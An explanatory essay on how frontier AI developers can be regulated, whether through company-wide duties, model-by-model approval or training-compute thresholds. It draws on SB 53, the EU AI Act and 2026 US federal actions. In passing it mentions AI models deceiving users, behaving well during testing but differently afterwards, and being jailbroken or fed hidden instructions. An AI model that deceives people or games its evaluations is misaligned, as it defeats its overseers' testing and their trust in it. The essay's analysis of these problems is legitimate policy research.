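# Entity-based and product-based regulation of frontier AI developers

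## What a rule for AI developers can attach to

Frontier AI regulation is the new and mostly unfinished body of law covering the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Drafters must choose what a law attaches to. It can require each model to pass a review, much as governments review new drugs. It can place ongoing duties on the company, roughly as governments do with banks. Or it can regulate only how people use AI, for example in hiring or lending. Actual statutes often mix these approaches.

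### Models, systems and developers

A model is a very large set of numbers and the design for computing with them. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful output. A model does nothing until someone adds software that takes in a question and returns an answer. The model plus that software is a system, and a system for a particular job, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool for sorting résumés, is an application. One model can be used in thousands of applications.

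The legal distinction between an AI model and an AI system is unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found the existing definitions ambiguous, especially at the boundary between the two terms. They propose counting only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model. A system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before any user types) and a database the chatbot consults would therefore belong to the system. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

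The boundary can decide who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of the app had elicited the material. Sun and colleagues also describe Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which the data protection authority imposed because of the personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to it, although the data may well have stayed in the model.

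A developer is whoever creates the model, as in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). A deployer is whoever puts a system into use, often a different company, such as a bank that buys a tool for sorting loan applications.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a yardstick because models of a given type tend to become more capable when trained with more compute, and because compute is fairly easy to define and check, as Toner and Fist explained after a series of expert workshops in 2023. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The term is ordinarily used more loosely, as in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*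 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), where it means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

The last term is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. This can be riskier than external deployment because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a company may let an internal system write code on its servers or launch training runs, which it would not allow a customer's chatbot to do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that build them before anyone outside sees them. Statutes do not always count internal use as deployment. In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so separate provisions have to cover internal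 use.

### Products, companies and uses

Product-based regulation applies to each product separately, so the maker must comply for each one. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration first certifies the design of an aircraft and all its parts, then separately approves the manufacture of copies (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025). The equivalent for AI would be a review of each model or each application.

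Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of what the company is or does, and it governs the company's conduct as a whole. Its best-known advocates in the AI debate are the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) describes dangers that are unrelated to the properties of any particular model, and that an inspector could miss even after testing every model the company has. A developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety-critical systems, or quietly abolish the internal body responsible for preventing such failures.

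Use-based regulation applies to what an AI system is used for, whoever built it. Its appeal is that it leaves developers free to experiment and regulates only uses that could harm someone. Because AI has so many uses, such a rule can be very broad, as Texas House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, shows. The bill covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affects a person's access to, or terms for, anything in thirteen listed fields, including parole, schooling, jobs, housing, insurance, household utilities and voting. Developers had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits and risks. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. Both needed a risk management policy, and even distributors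 had to withdraw a system from the market if they had reason to know it broke the rules.

HB 1709 would have required paperwork from hospitals, insurers and utilities that had never trained a model and could not easily answer technical questions about one. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this burden with a small business that advertises a job on social media and might have to write an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The example overstates the bill's reach, because the bill exempted small businesses and counted a system as a substantial factor only if the system weighed more heavily in the decision than anything else. The example applies better to a large employer, though a court would still have had to decide whether showing someone an advertisement is a decision about employment.

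Lawmakers have since retreated from rules of this breadth. The sponsor of HB 1709 refiled it in March 2025 as a narrower bill, HB 149, which the governor signed in June 2025, IAPP reported. According to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, HB 149 no longer mentions high-risk systems and deals mostly with AI that government agencies use. The guide attributes the change to a shift in the political climate and to lobbying by technology companies. Colorado enacted a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before the original version had ever been enforced. The new law is narrower and is due to take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The EU has kept its duties for high-risk uses but moved the date for many of them from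 August 2026 to December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. These changes don't prove that broad use-based rules would have failed, but they do suggest that a law affecting so many businesses attracts many opponents.

For frontier risks, a more basic difficulty is that the user is often the wrong person to regulate. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, a business that rents access to it will generally have no way of finding out, and may itself be deceived. If the developer runs the model only in-house, there is no outside user to regulate. Conversely, a law for frontier developers would do little about algorithmic discrimination and disinformation, which Toner and Fist observe do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. The two kinds of law can coexist. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in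 July 2026, would stop states from adding their own catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states would remain free to regulate deployers and users.

### The trigger and the duty

So far "entity-based" has covered two separate choices. The trigger is the test that decides whether the law applies to a given company, and the duty is what the company must then do. A law can use a fact about a model as the trigger and still impose duties that cover the whole company, or it can use a fact about the company as the trigger and impose duties that cover only particular models.

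SB 53 contains every combination. The table draws on the statute in AGORA and, for whistleblower protections, on the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

| | Duty owed for each model | Duty owed across the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: a fact about a model** (the developer has trained one with more than 10^26 operations) | Publish a transparency report before or when deploying each new frontier model | Do not gag or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger |
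| **Trigger: a fact about the company** (annual revenue above $500 million, on top of the compute test) | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to each of those reports | Write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers governance, security and internal use |

The top right cell is the mixed case. Training a single large model brings a developer under the whistleblower rule, but the rule then protects employees who report dangers from any of the developer's activities, not just from that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step. It can address governance and insider threats, though it keeps the flaws of using compute to decide who is covered. The trigger in the bottom row still depends partly on models, since a company with large revenues but no frontier model has no obligations under SB 53. A trigger based only on the company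 would be something like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, annual spending on AI research above a set amount.

Keeping the two choices separate makes it easier to see which one an objection applies to. If a critic shows that a dangerous model can be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, the problem is with the trigger, which a legislature could change without changing the duties.

Deciding what counts as a new model is a different problem. Developers fine-tune, combine and re-release models all the time, so any duty owed for each model needs a rule for when a changed model is new enough for the duty to apply again. SB 53 requires a fresh report for a "substantially modified" model and has large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a model meets that standard. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official write the criteria. Ball and Ramakrishnan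 would avoid the question by having developers regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models they hold. They present this as an advantage of an entity-based trigger, but it seems to come from the duty, since a statute with a compute trigger could require the same periodic disclosure. SB 53 already comes close by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

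### Drugs, banks and AI models

Governments regulate drugs mainly one at a time and banks mainly as firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how much a product's risk depends on what the firm does after the sale. A drug that has left the factory will rarely become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next, even if the company's management falls apart. A bank account is a promise that the bank has to keep performing, so a failure in the bank's processes can make a safe account risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it makes sense to regulate the firm when a product's danger depends continually, and in many ways, on the firm's conduct. They also consider pace, since drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, whereas financial products change quickly and differ from one firm to the next.

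Both industries mix entity-based and product-based regulation. Consumer protection law governs particular financial products, and aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and separately approve its manufacture. We can use the criterion to decide which kind of regulation to emphasize.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it can change the model, system prompt, filters and monitoring on any day. Meanwhile, outsiders keep looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards, and for chances to plant hidden instructions in web pages that the model will read. Whether last month's safety test is still informative depends on how well the developer has kept up, so regulating such a model is much more like supervising a bank than approving a drug.

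Company-wide duties do not suit every danger, because some dangers lie in the model itself. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, it has that ability however well the company behaves, and finding it requires testing the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan hold that safety is often best understood as a property of the surrounding systems and processes, but allow that it may sometimes be a property of the model. Much of the case for company-wide duties depends on how often safety is a property of the model, which is an empirical question.

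Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer can no longer patch, monitor or withdraw the copies. In that respect the model resembles a shipped drug, but unlike a pill, it can change after it is released. Strangers can retrain it to remove its refusals or connect it to new tools, so the risk can grow without any action by the developer. Duties on the developer's later conduct will do little about those copies. The decision to publish matters most, which is an argument for examining the specific model when the developer makes that decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is consistent with this argument. It lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can amount to a "substantial modification", and it requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model.

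A model used only inside the company that developed it is hard to regulate as a product, because nobody has sold it. Kwon and Casper argue that AI law has inherited from product markets the assumptions that development ends before deployment begins, that the risks come from use outside the company, and that obligations start when the product reaches the market. They read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal proposal, as having no means of enforcement against a system used only in-house, however capable. A rule for such systems can easily attach only to the company, because there may be no product to regulate for a long time.

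The US Food and Drug Administration's Software Precertification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is one well-documented attempt to move an industry from product-based regulation, as with drugs, toward entity-based regulation, as with banks. The agency tried appraising the makers of medical software so that their individual products would need less review. The pilot's difficulties are a fair guide to what a regulator of AI developers would run into, because medical software, like an AI model offered as a service, keeps changing after it goes on sale, and the agency had decades of practice at reviewing products.

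## Approving each model before release

Proposals to review AI models one at a time are usually based on drug regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime for AI at a congressional hearing in 2023, and several licensing proposals have followed. The analogy was loose, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024) tried to make it more precise in *An FDA for AI?*. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of FDA drug regulation.

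They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a later step, usually releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. The regime needs both the tests and the veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results but did not tie them to any decision about release, so it was not approval regulation. A rule that a company must pay a fee or file a form before it starts selling is not approval regulation either.

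### What testing and a veto achieve together

A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people in a series of trials. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, receives the results in an enormous dossier, and decides whether to approve the drug. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the agency's power to set rules for testing and its power to withhold approval each make the other more useful. The agency can write detailed rules for testing because the company needs its approval at the end. It also sets a higher bar for launch than the company would, so the company does more testing. Most of the system's cost comes from the trials, and little from the agency's decision.

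A company still has good reason to stay in good standing with the regulator after its first approval. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable drug company depends on future approvals. Something similar is probably true in AI, where customers tend to leave a model once a better one appears.

Approving each frontier model before release would give the regulator evidence of danger before the harm occurs. Under a company-wide rule, the regulator often learns that a company's processes were bad only after something has gone wrong. Examining a specific model also suits dangers that lie in the model itself, and the approval decision gives the regulator a clear point at which to refuse. Refusing one model is a much smaller step than suspending a company's licence to operate, so a developer has more reason to believe that the regulator would do it.

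The case is best for models whose weights the developer means to publish, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that all this would carry over to AI. They argue that drug approval works because of conditions that took most of a century to build, and that frontier AI does not clearly meet them yet. Some of their doubts are specific to product review, but others would apply to any regulator of AI, including one that supervised companies.

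A frontier model is hard to define as a product because, unlike a drug molecule, it keeps changing, and any change can alter the risk. Carpenter (2024) points out in an earlier working paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that a regulator can miss a dangerous model in two ways. If the definition is too narrow, the model never comes up for review. A definition that is too broad brings in so many harmless models that examiners have too little time for each and approve the dangerous one by mistake. Changes to a model also make evidence harder to pool. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients with a hip implant because their implants are much the same, but an incident with one version of a model may be weak evidence about the next version.

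Company-level regulation avoids most of this problem, since a duty to manage risk covers whatever the company builds. But if a customer modifies a model in a way that makes it more dangerous, the original developer's duties cover that change only indirectly.

The uncertainty about harm is a deeper problem. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and there are established ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Carpenter puts the point in terms of probability theory. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are separate ways in which a product could cause harm, no two of which can happen together, the probability of some harm is the sum

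P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

To work this out, a regulator needs to know the possible harms and the probability of each. The economist Frank Knight described cases in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and with frontier AI, regulators may not even know all the possible harms.

The usual substitute is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions, and note that both are limited because testers mostly try what they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

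A company-level regulator would face the same uncertainty, because it could hardly decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate without some idea of the risks they were meant to address. Its advantage is that it would not have to settle the matter on one date and could ask for changes as people learn more. Stress testing comes from the supervision of firms, and Carpenter knew of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a financial product is released. Anyone who wants to base a model's approval on red-teaming would therefore have to work out what result counts as a pass.

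Unlike a bad drug, a dangerous model can harm people who never use it, including those in countries whose regulators never reviewed it. Developers might also move to wherever the rules are loosest. Regulating companies instead of models has the same problems, because a government has as much trouble inspecting a foreign laboratory as vetoing a foreign model. Carpenter and Ezell offer one encouraging precedent from drug regulation, where Europe long had looser approval rules than the United States but moved toward the stricter standard.

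The last difficulty is that regulators can't easily see what AI companies do. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, outside statisticians and a registration with the FDA. AI developers test their own models on their own computers and share what they choose. A company-level regime needs more visibility than a product-level one because it has to observe the whole organization. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners in the United States in 2022, and bank supervisors see hundreds of indicators for each firm every quarter. Nothing comparable exists for AI. But regulation tends to make firms easier to observe, because they have to set up compliance departments that produce records. And very large training runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying it could report them.

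Even the FDA loses some control over a product once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. This loss of control should concern supporters of approval for AI more than supporters of approval for drugs, because a model offered as a service keeps changing after it is approved.

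Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they do not rule it out. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they reached the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof that they work in 1962. AI regulation could develop in the same gradual way, starting with reporting duties. But Carpenter and Ezell also see a flaw in waiting, because the worst harms from AI might come first and be hard to undo.

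### Federal practice since June 2026

The United States has no statute that requires approval of frontier models, but President Trump signed an executive order on them on June 2, 2026. He had abandoned a similar draft on May 21 because he thought it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The designation therefore depends on the model's measured ability, not on its training compute or the size of the company.

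The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

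This adds to existing testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reported in May 2026 that many of the other leading developers had just joined. On paper, federal policy therefore let the government test models but not block their release.

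Ten days after the order, the government used a veto without the tests. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter directing it to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Amazon's report of a jailbreak had apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

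The legal basis, export control law, looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can confidentially notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence use by users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce's letter covered nearly every foreigner and did not identify any such use. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

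Even if the models are controlled technology, using one probably does not count as exporting it. The user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code. Commerce's export bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce's best reply would be that a rival can distill a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23.

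In the third episode, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. The company wrote that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces the announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). That account is second-hand, and it describes more government control than the public announcement does. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. No agency issued an order, so the legal basis was OpenAI's consent.

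The framework remains secret. An official told CBS News that it was complete in early August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on September 1 to obtain the framework's text, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On October 30 the government declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of withheld records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

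Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers, a problem Conner complained about in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Allen describes it as applying to models whose code is not public. If that is right, it leaves out models with published weights, for which a review before release would do the most good. The government's influence may also extend to foreign testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to a Reuters story published in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

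The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, considers this a licensing system and argues that after the Fable letter no developer could treat a government request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already reached much the same view in June. The two best-documented cases support a narrower conclusion. The government forced one model off the market for a time on doubtful authority, and got another company to delay a launch by asking, which shows that it can obtain the effect of a veto without a statute. Just Security argues, however, that the administration could not lawfully make preclearance mandatory without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

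### Delay, small developers and political discretion

The first complaint about approval is that it slows companies down. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could hold back American developers and help Chinese competitors. So far the delays have been short. Twelve days passed between OpenAI's preview and the reported clearance, and the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Delays that short would matter little to a developer with a several-month lead. A staged release also lets the people who defend hospitals and power grids use a model while the review continues.

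But these were quick, informal reviews of two prominent models. Reviews that demanded evidence comparable to that from a drug trial would take much longer, and the queue would grow if every substantial modification needed its own approval. The delay depends largely on details such as what counts as a new model and whether the developer may release the model if the regulator misses a deadline.

Small developers also worry that testing and paperwork, which cost a large company little relative to its revenue, could put a start-up out of business. Carpenter and Ezell agree that smaller organizations are less able to comply. The standard reply is that very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a well-chosen trigger would exempt everyone else. The government can also run the tests itself, as CAISI does. These replies don't fully answer the worry, because training methods keep getting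 cheaper and a trigger based on what a model can do, like the one in the June order, could catch a small company with one very capable model. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few firms, which is the kind of market critics fear it would create.

The events of 2026 have strengthened the objection about political discretion more than any other. An official who can hold up a product worth billions of dollars can ask for favors, or punish a company the president dislikes. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Before the events of 2026, the James Madison Institute had made the general point that once someone creates a choke point, every later administration can use it.

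Defenders of approval can fairly answer that none of the June decisions followed the method they recommend. Under approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, the regulator bases its decision on required tests. A statute could add published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. If judges treat a model's output as protected speech, the First Amendment would require procedural safeguards of this kind for any licence. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Bills now before Congress include emergency powers over individual models.

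These safeguards would make abuse harder to hide, although the president would still appoint the people who run the reviews. The James Madison Institute would rather keep testing voluntary. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball, the advocate of entity-based regulation, and Kevin Frazier. Under their proposal, developers would agree to give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The GPT-5.6 episode is evidence against relying on voluntary testing. A voluntary review turned into something close to an approval within a month of the order, and because no law governed it, OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no obvious decision to appeal.

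### Dangers that arise before release

Even a perfectly run approval process would start late, because an AI model can pose risks before release. Drug companies abandon many molecules before they reach the market, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that these pose little risk of theft or misuse. But a thief who copies the weights of an unreleased AI model has a working model, whether or not a regulator has reviewed it. The developer may also have used the model in-house for months before applying to release it, or may never apply. The June order has this gap too, because it measures the period of government access back from the planned release to trusted partners.

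Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for a large training run, certain later modifications, or operating a large data center. If approval were required between training and internal use, the regulator could still test the model, but it would need enough information about the company to know that the model existed and that staff had not started using it. Requiring approval before training would protect against more risks, but the regulator would have no model to test. It could instead review the company, including how its earlier models turned out, how well it guards model weights, and what it plans to do if the new model proves dangerous.

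## Training-compute thresholds and fast-changing models

Most frontier AI laws have used training compute to determine what they cover. Critics have objected to that choice since 2024, when developers began making models much more capable with methods that add little training compute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The choice of training compute as a threshold depends on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As a developer adds compute, with data and parameters to match, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2×10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Such jumps are a reason to look closely at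 any model trained on an unprecedented scale, since nobody can be sure beforehand what it will be able to do.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is also the most practical yardstick available. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Many language models allow a shortcut,

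C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5×10^22 operations.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. No one can test the model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released. A compute trigger can therefore apply early enough to deal with theft and risky internal use. Cloud companies can help check the figure, and a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. One of Nvidia's A100 chips would perform about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^26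 operations in a week would take more than half a million of them.

### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated figure for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. No known model had passed 10^26, so in practice the main threshold applied to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

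The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set its training-compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, low enough to include GPT-4. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that around 20 models appeared to exceed it by the end of that year. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training begins. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

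According to Pistillo and Villalobos, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds from 2027. An earlier draft also included any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model from 2024.

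Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether a law should depend on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. California nevertheless kept the 10^26 figure in SB 53 a year later, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too.

### How a threshold misses capable models

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case against compute triggers, which runs roughly as follows:

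1. A compute threshold picks out dangerous models only insofar as training compute predicts what a model can do.
2. A model's abilities now also depend heavily on reinforcement learning and on the compute it uses while answering.
3. Developers can therefore build very capable models that stay below the threshold.
4. Many small models working together can be as dangerous as one large model.
5. Developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that "a new model" has no clean boundary.
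6. A threshold will therefore miss some of the systems that matter most, and will miss more of them over time.

Defenders of thresholds agree that compute is a proxy. The evidence for the next step in the argument dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming, and it did better the longer it could think. Other leading developers soon copied the method. Post-training, meaning all training after the initial training on text, had once taken about 1% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated its share at 10 to 20%.

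Compute spent on answering, called inference compute, can substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually lets a developer train with about 100 times less. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that might take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. Most consumer products would not be viable if each answer cost 100 times more. But someone looking for a serious flaw in a bank's software may need only a few good answers, so the model trained with less compute could be just as dangerous in the cases that worry legislators.

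Small models have also improved quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. The AI developer Cohere had already pointed out in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion.

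Company-wide duties only partly solve this, because they often refer back to the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to "each frontier model". A capable model below the 10^26 threshold could therefore fall outside the framework even though its developer is covered.

Training compute doesn't measure how many models are working together, either. A hundred copies of a small model count the same as one, because copying a model requires no further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models, a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but letting them work together would create the danger.

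The European Commission partly solves the boundary problem by treating everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. The compute total can therefore only go up, and a developer that starts below the threshold has to keep counting. The rule is clear, but if developers kept training one model for years, the total would partly reflect the model's age. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a model keeps learning while customers use it. If all that use counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually cross the threshold.

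Changes by outsiders need a separate rule. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047's fine-tuning figure was similar, at 30% of its main threshold. Both rules spare businesses that make small adjustments, but they can miss a change that uses little compute and makes a model much more dangerous. They can also miss new tools and other software around the model, which add no training compute.

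Two long-run trends give some idea of where a 10^26 threshold stands in late 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training runs now use well over 10^27 operations. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, about 5×10^24 operations would now achieve what 10^26 would have achieved when Biden signed his order.

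These are extrapolations, and the growth in compute may have slowed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites reports that leading developers were disappointed with their latest big training runs, and the six-month doubling time is an average over 13 years, so it could hide a recent slowdown. But if the two trends are even roughly right, the threshold still covers the companies with the largest models while missing a growing number of models that would have alarmed its drafters. It also covers more and more companies that are well behind the frontier, which Ball and Ramakrishnan worry will use up regulators' limited time. Their argument therefore seems right that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, but it is weaker against using compute to identify the leading developers.

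### What counts as training compute

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It uses another 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1×10^25 on having an older model write practice problems for the new one to train on. Pretraining and reinforcement learning total 9.5×10^25, just under the American threshold. Including the practice problems, a kind of synthetic data, brings the total to 1.05×10^26, so the new model exceeds the threshold only if generating data counts as training.

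The published rules disagree about this. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, and the FRONTIER Act's definition is nearly the same. The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including synthetic data that they keep private. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count everything a project uses, even abandoned versions of the model, except work done purely for safety. The table applies each method to the American threshold. (The example is far above the EU's own threshold on any count.)

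| Counting rule | Total for the example | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | 8×10^25 | No |
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 9.5×10^25, if data generation is left out | Probably not |
| European Commission | 1.05×10^26 | Yes |
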